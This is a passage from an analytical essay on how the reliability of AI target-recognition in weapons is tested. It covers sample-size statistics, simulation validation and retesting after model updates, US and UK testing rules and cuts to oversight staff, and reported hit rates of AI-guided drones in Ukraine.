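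Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, found a similar spread for self-driving cars. Ordinary statistics would require 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. With 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough, but with 10% prior confidence the figure rises to 476 million. The method assumes the worst about everything the prior leaves open, so a weak prior requires more miles than no prior.

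A strong prior needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, because nobody can yet prove that a learned component is correct. A drone might have such a system to keep it inside a permitted area. But no simple rule can check whether a vehicle in an image is a tank, so the prior for recognition would probably rest on stored test images, with all their weaknesses.

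### Why false engagements are harder to bound

If a weapon succeeds against 59 tanks in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of tanks. But even a thousand perfect attacks on a range that contains only target vehicles provide no evidence about whether the weapon would attack civilian cars. A test for false engagements has to include many different things that the weapon should leave alone.

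The acceptable error rate is also much lower for non-targets. For 90% of alarms to be right in the earlier example, where one in every 100 objects is a target, a model could mistake only about one in 940 non-targets for a target. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 2,800 independent encounters with non-targets without a false alarm, while showing the model's 95% sensitivity takes 59 encounters with tanks without a miss. If a commander wanted at most one false alarm per 10,000 civilian vehicles, the test would need almost 30,000 encounters.

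These encounters have to resemble the ones the weapon will face in use. The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024) gives the example of farmers digging a drainage ditch, whom a model may mistake for soldiers digging a trench. Testing the model on thousands of parked cars would not reveal that error. Testers could collect encounters fairly cheaply by flying the camera and model over ordinary roads without a warhead, but peacetime traffic has few burned-out cars, refugee convoys or civilian pickups painted green.

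False engagements become more common as more civilian vehicles come into view, so a rate per flight measured over farmland cannot be used for a town. A rate per vehicle is easier to apply to other places, though it still changes with the kinds of vehicle and the background.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives priority to the more serious error. Its example is software that estimates shoppers' ages, where selling to a child is worse than asking an adult for identification. Testers set the threshold so that the software catches every child in the test, then measure how many adults it stops unnecessarily. For a weapon, testers would raise the threshold until the model flagged no civilian vehicle in the test as a tank, then count the tanks it still recognised.

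The method shows how much performance is lost to a cautious threshold, but one odd case can determine the result. In a simulation, a single outlier among 600 children pushed the threshold so high that the software stopped 29% of adults, compared with 23% in a separate test with 1,500 children. One harvester that looks like a tank could similarly lower a weapon's hit rate. Removing the harvester from the test would improve the score, but would be wrong if harvesters work in the area. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold after seeing the results can make the software look more reliable than it is. A safer procedure is to choose the threshold on one set of vehicles and test it on another.

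### What simulation adds

A computer can run a million simulated attacks overnight, including ones that would be dangerous or very rare on a range. It can put a school bus beside a tank, add smoke and repeat the attack from 500 directions. For this reason, the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), calls for simulation of infrequent and dangerous conditions. The Department's guidebook recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulation where possible, and treats simulation as a complement to live testing rather than a replacement.

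More runs reduce only one kind of error. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which stays the same regardless of sample size. If simulated fog is thinner than real fog, a million runs will produce a very precise estimate of reliability in the thinner fog.

Suppose a simulation gives a 97% success rate after a million runs, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.03 percentage points. Testers then make 40 live flights under the same conditions, and 34 succeed. If the true rate were 97%, six or more failures in 40 flights would happen only about 0.1% of the time, so the simulation almost certainly overestimates the success rate.

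Showing that a simulation matches the real weapon is harder than showing that it doesn't. Suppose the team decides to reject the simulation if at least four of the 40 flights fail. They would wrongly reject an accurate simulation about 3% of the time. But if the weapon's real success rate were 90%, with more than three times as many failures as predicted, they would detect the error only 58% of the time. Calculating these probabilities beforehand is called a power analysis, and the manual lists it as a way to decide how many live trials are enough.

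The manual also forbids validating a simulation with data that engineers used to build it. The live and simulated conditions must match, and the live trials should cover as much of the intended range of use as possible. Where there are no live data, testers must report the results as limited, and sometimes they may not be able to approve the simulation for those conditions. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, recommends comparing live and simulated results with formal statistical tests, which is better than judging by eye.

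For a camera-guided weapon, the comparison between simulated and real tests has to include the model's outputs as well as the drone's flight path. A simulated wood can look realistic to a person but lack the fine texture that the model relies on, so the test may underestimate the model's reliability. The test may overestimate it if a developer uses the same graphics software to make both the training pictures and the test, because the model may have learned the software's peculiarities. An independent simulation, which the guidebook recommends, reduces this second risk.

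### When the model changes

Each test result applies to a particular version of a weapon. Retraining can change a model's output for any picture, including pictures unrelated to the fault the engineers wanted to fix. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Repeating a full set of 59 live trials for each weekly update would take more than 3,000 trials a year for one set of conditions.

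It is tempting to assume that an update can only help. Littlewood and colleagues calculate how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the old version is known to fail in 5% of attacks, and engineers are 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the remaining 10% of cases, nothing limits how bad it could be, so before any new tests the most pessimistic estimate of its failure rate is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

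This is nearly three times the old rate. The figure is extreme because few updates make a weapon fail every time, but it shows that a small doubt about the update can matter more than a long record with the old version.

They also found that reusing the old version's prior for the new version is too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be better. For example, suppose there was a 50% chance that the old version never failed and a 50% chance that it failed 10% of the time, and the update reduces any 10% failure rate to 1%. After 59 tests without a failure, the old prior gives the new version an expected failure rate of 0.02%, but the correct figure is 0.36%, about 18 times higher. The update makes any remaining fault harder to detect, because 59 straight successes would nearly rule out a 10% failure rate but would occur more than half the time with a 1% rate.

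Regression testing can preserve part of the earlier evidence. Engineers run the old and new models on the same stored recordings and look for cases that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. If they find none in 299 independent recordings, they can be 95% confident that the update introduces failures in at most 1% of cases. If earlier tests had shown, also with 95% confidence, that the old model's recognition rate was at least 95%, the new model's rate would be at least 94%. The confidence in that combined result is at least 90%, because each estimate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. This works only if the recordings fairly represent the conditions in which the model will be used.

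An improved average can hide new failures. On 1,000 recordings, an update might correct 40 old mistakes and introduce 30 new ones, for a net gain of one percentage point in accuracy. If all 30 involve trucks in snow, the weapon has become less suitable for winter. Engineers therefore need to examine the changed answers separately.

Recordings also can't replace every flight. A drone steers according to what its model detects, so with a new model it may turn earlier and film a different scene from the one in the recording. Evidence about the battery or launcher should still apply if the update doesn't change them, but the tracking and final approach need new live trials if the model affects them.

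The stored recordings become less useful each time developers learn from them. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a model, each 90% reliable, in separate tests of 29 trials. The chance that at least one version passes every trial is about 62%, even though none is more than 90% reliable. Reusing one test set creates a similar risk, because developers can keep the version that happens to do well on it. Under the manual on AI-enabled systems, there must be an independent set of test data that developers never see, and that set should grow over time.

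### What a narrow task saves

Limiting the weapon in this example to one type of target, one kind of terrain and two levels of visibility cuts the 60 combinations to two. Showing 95% reliability in both then takes 118 successful trials instead of 3,540, and a team could plausibly repeat the 118 trials after a major update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that failures in a simpler system are easier to trace to a particular component, so engineers may spend less time working out what to fix.

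The saving in tests disappears if units use the weapon in conditions the tests didn't cover. Suppose 80% of flights stay within the tested conditions and 20% go to terrain where nobody has measured the weapon's reliability. The tests can then guarantee only 76% reliability across all flights (0.8 × 95%). The weapon may do much better, but showing this would require trials on the new terrain.

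## What governments require and what trials have found

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as expected. US policy sets no minimum number of trials or minimum hit rate, and officials decide how much testing is enough. CSIS notes that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The clauses described here come from the 2023 version.

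### Testing before a weapon enters service

The Pentagon's testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however it buys them. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures. They must also show that it completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else breaks off or requests more operator input. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

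Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, unless it is in an exempt category, such as supervised defences for crewed ships. At the first review, they check that the developers have a plan for testing. At the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that engineers have shown they can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its input data and how units use it, which amounts to a requirement to watch for distribution shift, although the directive doesn't use the term.

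Drones with terminal guidance usually don't need the senior review because they are semi-autonomous, but they must still be tested. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review and approval in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing, so on a plain reading the armed forces must still test a weapon with a waiver, but the three officials no longer have to check that they did. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers.

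The directive makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets no thresholds itself. This is defensible, because a drone that hunts warships on the open sea and one that hunts trucks near a town shouldn't have to meet the same limit on false engagements, and the directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. But outsiders can't learn from approval alone how often a weapon makes mistakes, and two approved weapons could have very different error rates.

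### When a change requires new tests

The directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon has passed its first operational tests, to make sure the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. Engineers should use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. The directive provides for more extensive tests when a change creates a new "operating state" or alters how the weapon moves from one state to another.

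A drone might have four states: search, track, attack and return. If engineers add a fifth, waiting for an operator's confirmation, the Pentagon's operational test office can order tests of the new state, and perhaps of the whole weapon. If they retrain the recognition model instead, the four states and the written rules for moving between them stay the same, but the drone may now mistake a harvester for a tank and go from search to attack when it should have kept searching.

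The general duty to test every change still applies to a retrained model. But the specific grounds for a full retest suit hand-written code better than learned recognition, because the most important changes to a learned model can leave the weapon's structure the same. Testers could close much of this gap by treating recognition as a critical safety feature and comparing the old and new models' outputs after each update.

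The armed forces also have to monitor whether changes in a weapon's surroundings call for more testing, even if nobody has changed the weapon itself. A detector tested in summer, for example, could need more trials before winter. This is the right principle for a narrow model, but it depends on having people to do the monitoring.

### Legal reviews and British policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

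A legal review of a weapon needs the results of reliability tests. The law of war prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, so a lawyer has to know what the weapon is likely to hit by mistake. The lawyer would need its rate of false engagements in the places where commanders intend to use it. That rate is much harder to measure than the share of tanks the weapon recognises, which would not show what it is likely to hit by mistake.

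Article 36 doesn't specify how many tests a state must run, and it doesn't require the state to publish its findings. It also leaves open when an update turns an old weapon into a new one. A state that reviews a drone once and then retrains its model every week could be using software very different from the version its lawyers assessed.

The British Ministry of Defence set out its rules for AI in 2024 in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The rules put into practice the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The word "demonstrably" makes the ministry responsible for producing evidence, but someone still has to decide how much is enough, as with "sufficient confidence" in the US directive.

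### Fewer people to check the results

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether weapons work before troops receive them. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts after a May 2025 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the cuts included some of the officers who assess individual weapons. GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, and warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

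The cuts matter especially for learned models because several of the directive's retesting clauses apply only "as directed by" this office. Its staff must notice that a weapon has changed, understand what the change could do and order the tests. Frequent updates give a smaller staff more of these decisions to make.

The office also oversees few of the weapons that the Pentagon is trying to buy fastest. In February 2026, its list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The other 95 or so don't get its independent check on test results. They may still be tested, since the armed forces run their own tests and the directive applies with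 or without the office's oversight.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A GAO report from December 2025 suggests that restoring the old arrangements would not be enough. The auditors were concerned that weapon testing in general is reactive, when it could inform a programme's decisions from the start. For a recognition model, involving testers early would let them ask for pictures of snow or civilian trucks before engineers had finished collecting the training data.

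A later GAO survey covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance data or support tactical decisions. Officials on six of the projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A team that looks for risks should find some, so it is more worrying that officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo and encourage such monitoring.

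Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest.

Cuts to civilian protection staff could make errors harder to find after a weapon enters service. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90%, and US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties went from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times, citing Politico. A drone that mistakes a farm truck for a military vehicle and destroys it may log a successful attack, and the error can count as a hit in the weapon's record if nobody investigates the site.

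### Faster approval

The June memorandum required the Pentagon to revise the directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing. His concern is plausible, but a revision limited to "unnecessary" barriers could remove duplicated paperwork and keep the trials.

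A memorandum on defences against drones, signed in September 2026, gives some idea of how faster approval could work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes four changes that bear on testing:

- The armed forces may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If one part of the government has already cleared a system or accepted a test result, others facing the same threat must use its documentation.
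- Officials will issue interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk.
- Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the system. This is sensible, because soldiers who wait months for a defence against drones may be killed by drones before it arrives. Repeating an identical test of a launcher or a battery adds little. With a learned model, though, officials have to be careful about what they count as the same use. A detector that spots drones against the sky above a desert base may give many more false alarms above a coastal town full of gulls, even though the software and the job are the same.

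The Pentagon is also changing who tests autonomous weapons. Hegseth's Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, gives development testing to a small office for uncrewed systems. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. When one organisation both tests and deploys weapons, its testers are closer to the people who will use them, but it also has a reason to be lenient when a test threatens to delay a deployment.

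MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. Competitions are a good way to find the best of several weapons, but even the best may not be good enough. For example, the winner among five drones might hit only 60% of its targets.

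The Carnegie Endowment paper on military AI lists testing and oversight among the barriers that slow the US military's adoption of AI, but argues that the Pentagon should modernise them rather than remove them. It recommends clear minimum requirements and investment in test sites and red-teaming, where testers play the enemy and try to make a system fail. Its main argument is that soldiers won't make much use of AI they don't trust, so weak testing could slow adoption.

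The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing, as Liang describes. Autonomous weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These reports would help engineers find faults, but to estimate an error rate they would also need to know how many times each weapon was used, since ten false engagements could come from 100 attacks or 10,000. The draft may not become law, and the House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

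### The Air Force's missile-recognition test

Governments rarely publish test results for military recognition models. One exception came in December 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes his account.

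The program performed well when it first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, and Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

The 90% in the article's headline refers to the program's confidence in its answers after the change, when it was mostly wrong. It does not refer to the program's accuracy before the change, which Simpson didn't give.

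This confidence would be a serious problem in a weapon that relied on a score threshold. Suppose the program gave 100 answers with an average score of 0.9, and only 25 were right. Because no score can be higher than 1, at least 50 answers must have scored 0.8 or more to produce that average. At most 25 of those can be right, so a weapon that attacked whenever the score reached 0.8 would be wrong in at least half of its attacks.

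The 25% figure is harder to interpret, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The angle alone could explain a large drop, as it did in Shaya's radar experiments. But the number of missiles could also matter if the testers scored whole pictures rather than individual missiles. If a picture shows four missiles and the program recognises each one independently 70% of the time, it finds most of the missiles but gets all four right in only 24% of pictures.

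Simpson also didn't say how many pictures were used, so the 25% may be a very rough estimate. His account is good evidence that a military model can fail badly and confidently after conditions change, but poor evidence of how much performance usually drops, partly because officials are more likely to describe a striking failure than an ordinary result.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. He was right that pictures from the second sensor would probably have helped, but the Air Force can't always get them. As Defense One notes, developers of self-driving cars can film pedestrians from every side, whereas pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce and may all come from the same kind of satellite or drone.

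### Project Maven in snow

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, has grown into a system that combines data from many sources and suggests possible targets. It supports human analysts and does not steer weapons. Air Force Times reports that in 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven an official long-term programme and pushed for all branches of the US military to adopt it by September.

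Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and only about 30% in snow. The Army has since had time to improve the software, so these figures may not reflect its current performance. They also don't include false alarms. Still, they are unusual in comparing people with software and in giving a separate result for bad weather.

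The effect of a 30% recognition rate depends on how analysts use the software. In the table, analysts recognise 84% of tanks in all weather, and their mistakes are independent of Maven's.

| Who looks for the tanks | Tanks found overall | Tanks found in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Maven alone | 60% | 30% |
| Analysts check only what Maven flags | 50% | 25% |
| Analysts search everything and also receive Maven's suggestions | 94% | 89% |

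If analysts look only where Maven points, they never see the tanks it misses, and they wrongly reject some of those it finds. If they also search for themselves, even a weak model helps them find slightly more tanks than they would alone. Both assumptions are generous, because snow also makes tanks harder for people to see, and a tank hidden from the software is often hidden from an analyst. Analysts who check Maven's suggestions can also reject its false alarms. An autonomous weapon with the same model would have no analyst to find the tanks it missed or reject its false alarms, so Maven's usefulness to analysts is not evidence that its recognition is good enough for a weapon that acts alone.

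### Trials that failed for other reasons

A weapon can fail a trial without its recognition model making a mistake. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software failed during a US Navy exercise off California that May. It also reported that a ground test damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed Fury jet, and that a test of its Anvil drone interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and do not mean its technology is fundamentally flawed.

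The boats' software problem affected control of the boats, not target recognition, and the other two incidents had even less to do with recognition. All three are relevant to whether Anduril's products are dependable, but they do not show how well its models distinguish a tank from a truck. Anduril's reply is fair but incomplete. Developers run tests partly to find faults, but whether these failures were normal for early development depends on how often they recur after the company has tried to fix them.

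The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Virtus, a strike drone made by the German company Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts across two trials with British and German forces. Stark replied that crashes are a normal part of developing its drones. Four misses are a bad result but a small sample, since a drone that hits half the time would miss four times in a row about 6% of the time. The count also doesn't show whether a fault in the drone's controls, tracking or recognition caused the misses.

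Testers can separate these faults if they record how far each flight got. Suppose two of ten drones fail to launch, three lose their way, and five reach the area and film a tank. The model recognises the tank on four of those five flights, and all four drones hit it. A newspaper could accurately report that six of the ten drones failed, although the recognition model caused only one of those failures. Five flights are too few to say much about the model.

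## The combat record in Ukraine

Thousands of drones in Ukraine have attacked real targets with some form of automatic guidance, under jamming and against an enemy who hides, conditions that no test range comes close to matching. However, hardly anyone has published records detailed enough to show whether a drone failed because of a recognition fault or a flat battery. Armed forces, companies and journalists mostly report hit rates, and mostly for terminal guidance, where a pilot picks the target.

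### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

The best-known estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in March 2025 that automatic navigation raises the share of drone strikes that succeed from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several interviewees from different organisations agreed that the figures were correct. Their agreement is some evidence for the estimate, but it reflects their impressions rather than a count of launches, and the figures are not broken down by weather, target or type of drone.

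Operators set a loose standard for success, expecting the drone to come down within a "reasonable impact radius". It will probably hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily at a weak point. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, has the same limit. It guides the drone to the tank, but the hit may disable the tank without destroying it.

The apparent size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Bondar describes it as three to four times more success, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to 8-fold increase. Front-line operators told her that missions with small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the pilot steers by the drone's camera, typically succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. Compared with those pilots, the improvement is only 1.4- to 2.7-fold. That would still be a remarkable result for a system that soldiers learn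 to use in a day or less.

Some of the gain may also come from which units got the drones first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024 and built nearly 2 million drones that year, so about one in 200 had these features. If the best units received most of them, the 70–80% figure partly reflects those units' skill.

Bondar adds that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the estimate, since eight or nine drones per hit means a success rate of 11–13%. But the drone counts probably come from the same interviews, so they aren't a second measurement, and the many press reports repeating the estimate aren't either. Breaking Defense (2025) linked the improvement to AI models retrained on combat data, although Bondar's estimate is for navigation. A year later, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground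 robots* gave the same percentages from the 2025 interviews.

### Figures from makers and a 2026 trial

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells camera modules for FPV drones at about $70 each, has reported a similar jump. According to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said the share of drones hitting their targets rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary results from one brigade. Simpler guidance locks on to a patch of pixels and can lose a truck that drives into shadow or behind trees. Azhnyuk's module uses a neural network to recognise the truck as it passes through, so the learned model could plausibly account for part of the gain. But the figure comes from the seller and covers only one brigade. CSIS had also interviewed Azhnyuk, so his number and Bondar's may not be independent.

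The Bumblebee is an attack drone from a venture backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. DroneXL (2026), relaying an investigation by C. J. Chivers of the New York Times, puts the autonomous hit rate of Schmidt's drones in Ukraine at over 70%. The Bumblebee can dive on its target after heavy jamming cuts off the pilot, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of the same reporting. Developers and soldiers also called the new weapons brittle and often less precise than a skilled pilot. The automatic drone hits more often because it doesn't need a clear video feed, though a good pilot who has one may place the charge better.

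RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* describes the most useful newer evidence, a 2026 trial in which the government's defence technology platform Brave1 and the Ministry of Defence ran their first large comparison of terminal-guidance modules against moving ground targets. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed.

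If every module hit half the time, six or more of the seven would pass only about 6% of the time, so the group's hit rate is probably higher than half. A hit rate of about 76% for each would make six passes the expected result. That is close to what the interviewees told CSIS, and in this test, at least, all the modules had the same task. The published conditions don't mention jamming or concealment.

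| Source | Reported success | Basis | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Interviews | A pilot |
| The Fourth Law, in the Kyiv Independent | 80%, up from 20% | Preliminary results from one brigade | A pilot |
| Schmidt's drones, in DroneXL | Over 70% | Press investigation | Usually a pilot |
| Brave1 trial, in РБК-Украина | Six of seven companies hit at least twice in three attempts | Common test on moving targets | Set by the test |

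Brave1 also said that the number of targets hit with AI guidance had grown tenfold since the start of the year. This count doesn't show whether the hit rate rose, because units may have launched ten times as many of these drones.

### Failures up to mid-2025

Three months after the CSIS estimate, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, published a much less favourable review. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

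The clearest example from Ukraine is the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition with an automatic lock-on mode. Video from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Other footage suggests that Lancets hit some artillery pieces and rocket launchers, but none of it shows them pursuing camouflaged targets.

It is unclear from the video whether the Lancet lost track of the vehicle or mistook the debris for it. Either way, the operator had chosen a valid target and the drone attacked something else, so terminal guidance reduces false engagements but doesn't rule them out. If a civilian car had been where the debris was, people might have died. One video is enough to show that this failure can happen, but not to estimate how often it does.

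In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said its performance was mediocre on the small drones used along the front. He said these drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, he said, but units struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it.

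His account is hard to reconcile with CSIS's figure of 1 kilometre for the average range of target recognition in combat. Camera quality may explain much of the difference. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's drone footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, and a truck that a good digital camera shows clearly at a kilometre may be a blur on an analogue one at half that distance.

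Weather also made the drones less reliable. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it reached the car. In combat, it might have run out of battery or attacked something else that resembled the car.

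### What has changed since

The Brave1 trial tested two of the manufacturer's complaints, moving targets and a range of 500 metres. Six companies passed, which is a good sign that the better modules have improved, at least on drones with propellers of 10 inches or more. Terminal guidance has also become common. Trench Art, a website on military technology, describes a volunteer named Jajcay who left his drone unit disillusioned because jamming ruined so many attacks. It argues that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem.

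The technology has also moved to longer ranges. The Hornet, a $6,000 drone from Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, can fly more than 100 kilometres, and Ukrainian forces use it against Russian convoys, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. President Zelensky announced in May that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres, but this is another count given without the number of launches.

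The 2025 review is out of date on how widely armies use these drones, but less clearly so on recognition. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term, because a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

### Why a hit rate is weak evidence about recognition

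CSIS describes four causes of missed attacks: pilot error, jamming, hills and buildings that block the radio signal, and the difficulty of steering into a moving vehicle. None of these is a failure to recognise the target, so a module that takes over the steering can greatly raise the hit rate without improving recognition.

Suppose a pilot picks a valid target on 95% of flights. Under manual control, the radio link survives the final approach 30% of the time, and when it does, the pilot hits the target half the time. The success rate is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 14%. With a module that needs no link and hits 80% of the time after lock-on, the rate is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. These invented numbers closely match the reported jump, even though the same person recognizes the target in both cases.

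The location of jammers also matters, and the same module could do very well in one sector and look useless in another. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that locks on from 500 metres can fly through the jamming. But according to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that jammers were along the front line instead, which made it hard for drones to stay connected after launch. A drone lost there never gets close enough for its pilot to choose a target.

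Hit rates can easily leave out drones lost before lock-on. Suppose 100 drones are launched, 80 reach the area, 60 lock on to a target and 45 hit it. The maker can accurately report a 75% hit rate per lock-on, and a brigade commander can accurately complain that fewer than half the drones hit anything. Hit rates are rarely published with their denominators, and the complaint about quadcopters that couldn't get close enough suggests that the gap between the two rates has sometimes been wide.

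Video doesn't solve this, because units choose what to post. If a unit hits 40 targets in 100 attacks and posts 90% of its hits but only 10% of its misses, viewers see 36 hits and 6 misses, which looks like an 86% success rate. In automatic attacks, jamming that cuts the link also cuts the pilot's video, so the final seconds of the flights in which the software mattered most are missing unless another drone was filming.

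The figures also come from people with an interest in good results. Makers want orders, and soldiers who want more drones have reason to praise them. Bondar herself suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. "War's also a business," she told the Kyiv Independent. The 70–80% figure may still be right, and the 2026 trial makes it more believable for good modules in fair conditions. It is best read as an estimate of how often a drone reaches an object a person has selected.

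### The strikes on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled close to them in lorries. The SBU said it used 117 drones. Operators flew them remotely, but the SBU said some that lost their signal continued along a planned route using AI. The recognition software had reportedly learned what the bombers look like from retired Soviet aircraft in a Ukrainian museum.

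It is hard to think of a narrower task for a targeting model. The drones needed to recognise a few types of very large aircraft with distinctive outlines, parked in the open at known places. Few civilian objects on an airfield look like a strategic bomber. The planners also chose the day and the direction of approach, and surprise left the Russians no time to adapt. Museum aircraft have the same shape as those in service, so they provide training data about as close to an enemy's equipment as is possible without access to it.

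Even here, the museum aircraft didn't perfectly match the Russian bombers. Since 2023, Russian crews had been laying car tyres on the wings of some bombers, perhaps to confuse image-matching software, and the museum aircraft have none. Every aircraft in the museum has also stopped flying, so a model trained there can't learn to tell a working bomber from a derelict one.

The SBU claimed hits on 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, with roughly 10 destroyed. Dividing either number by the 117 drones doesn't give a hit rate, because several drones may have struck the same aircraft and others may have failed long before they had to recognize a target. No one has published how many drones finished their attacks automatically or whether the learned model changed the outcome of any attack. The operation is good evidence that careful planners can make the recognition task easy,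 but it doesn't show how often the model was right.

### The claim of June 2026

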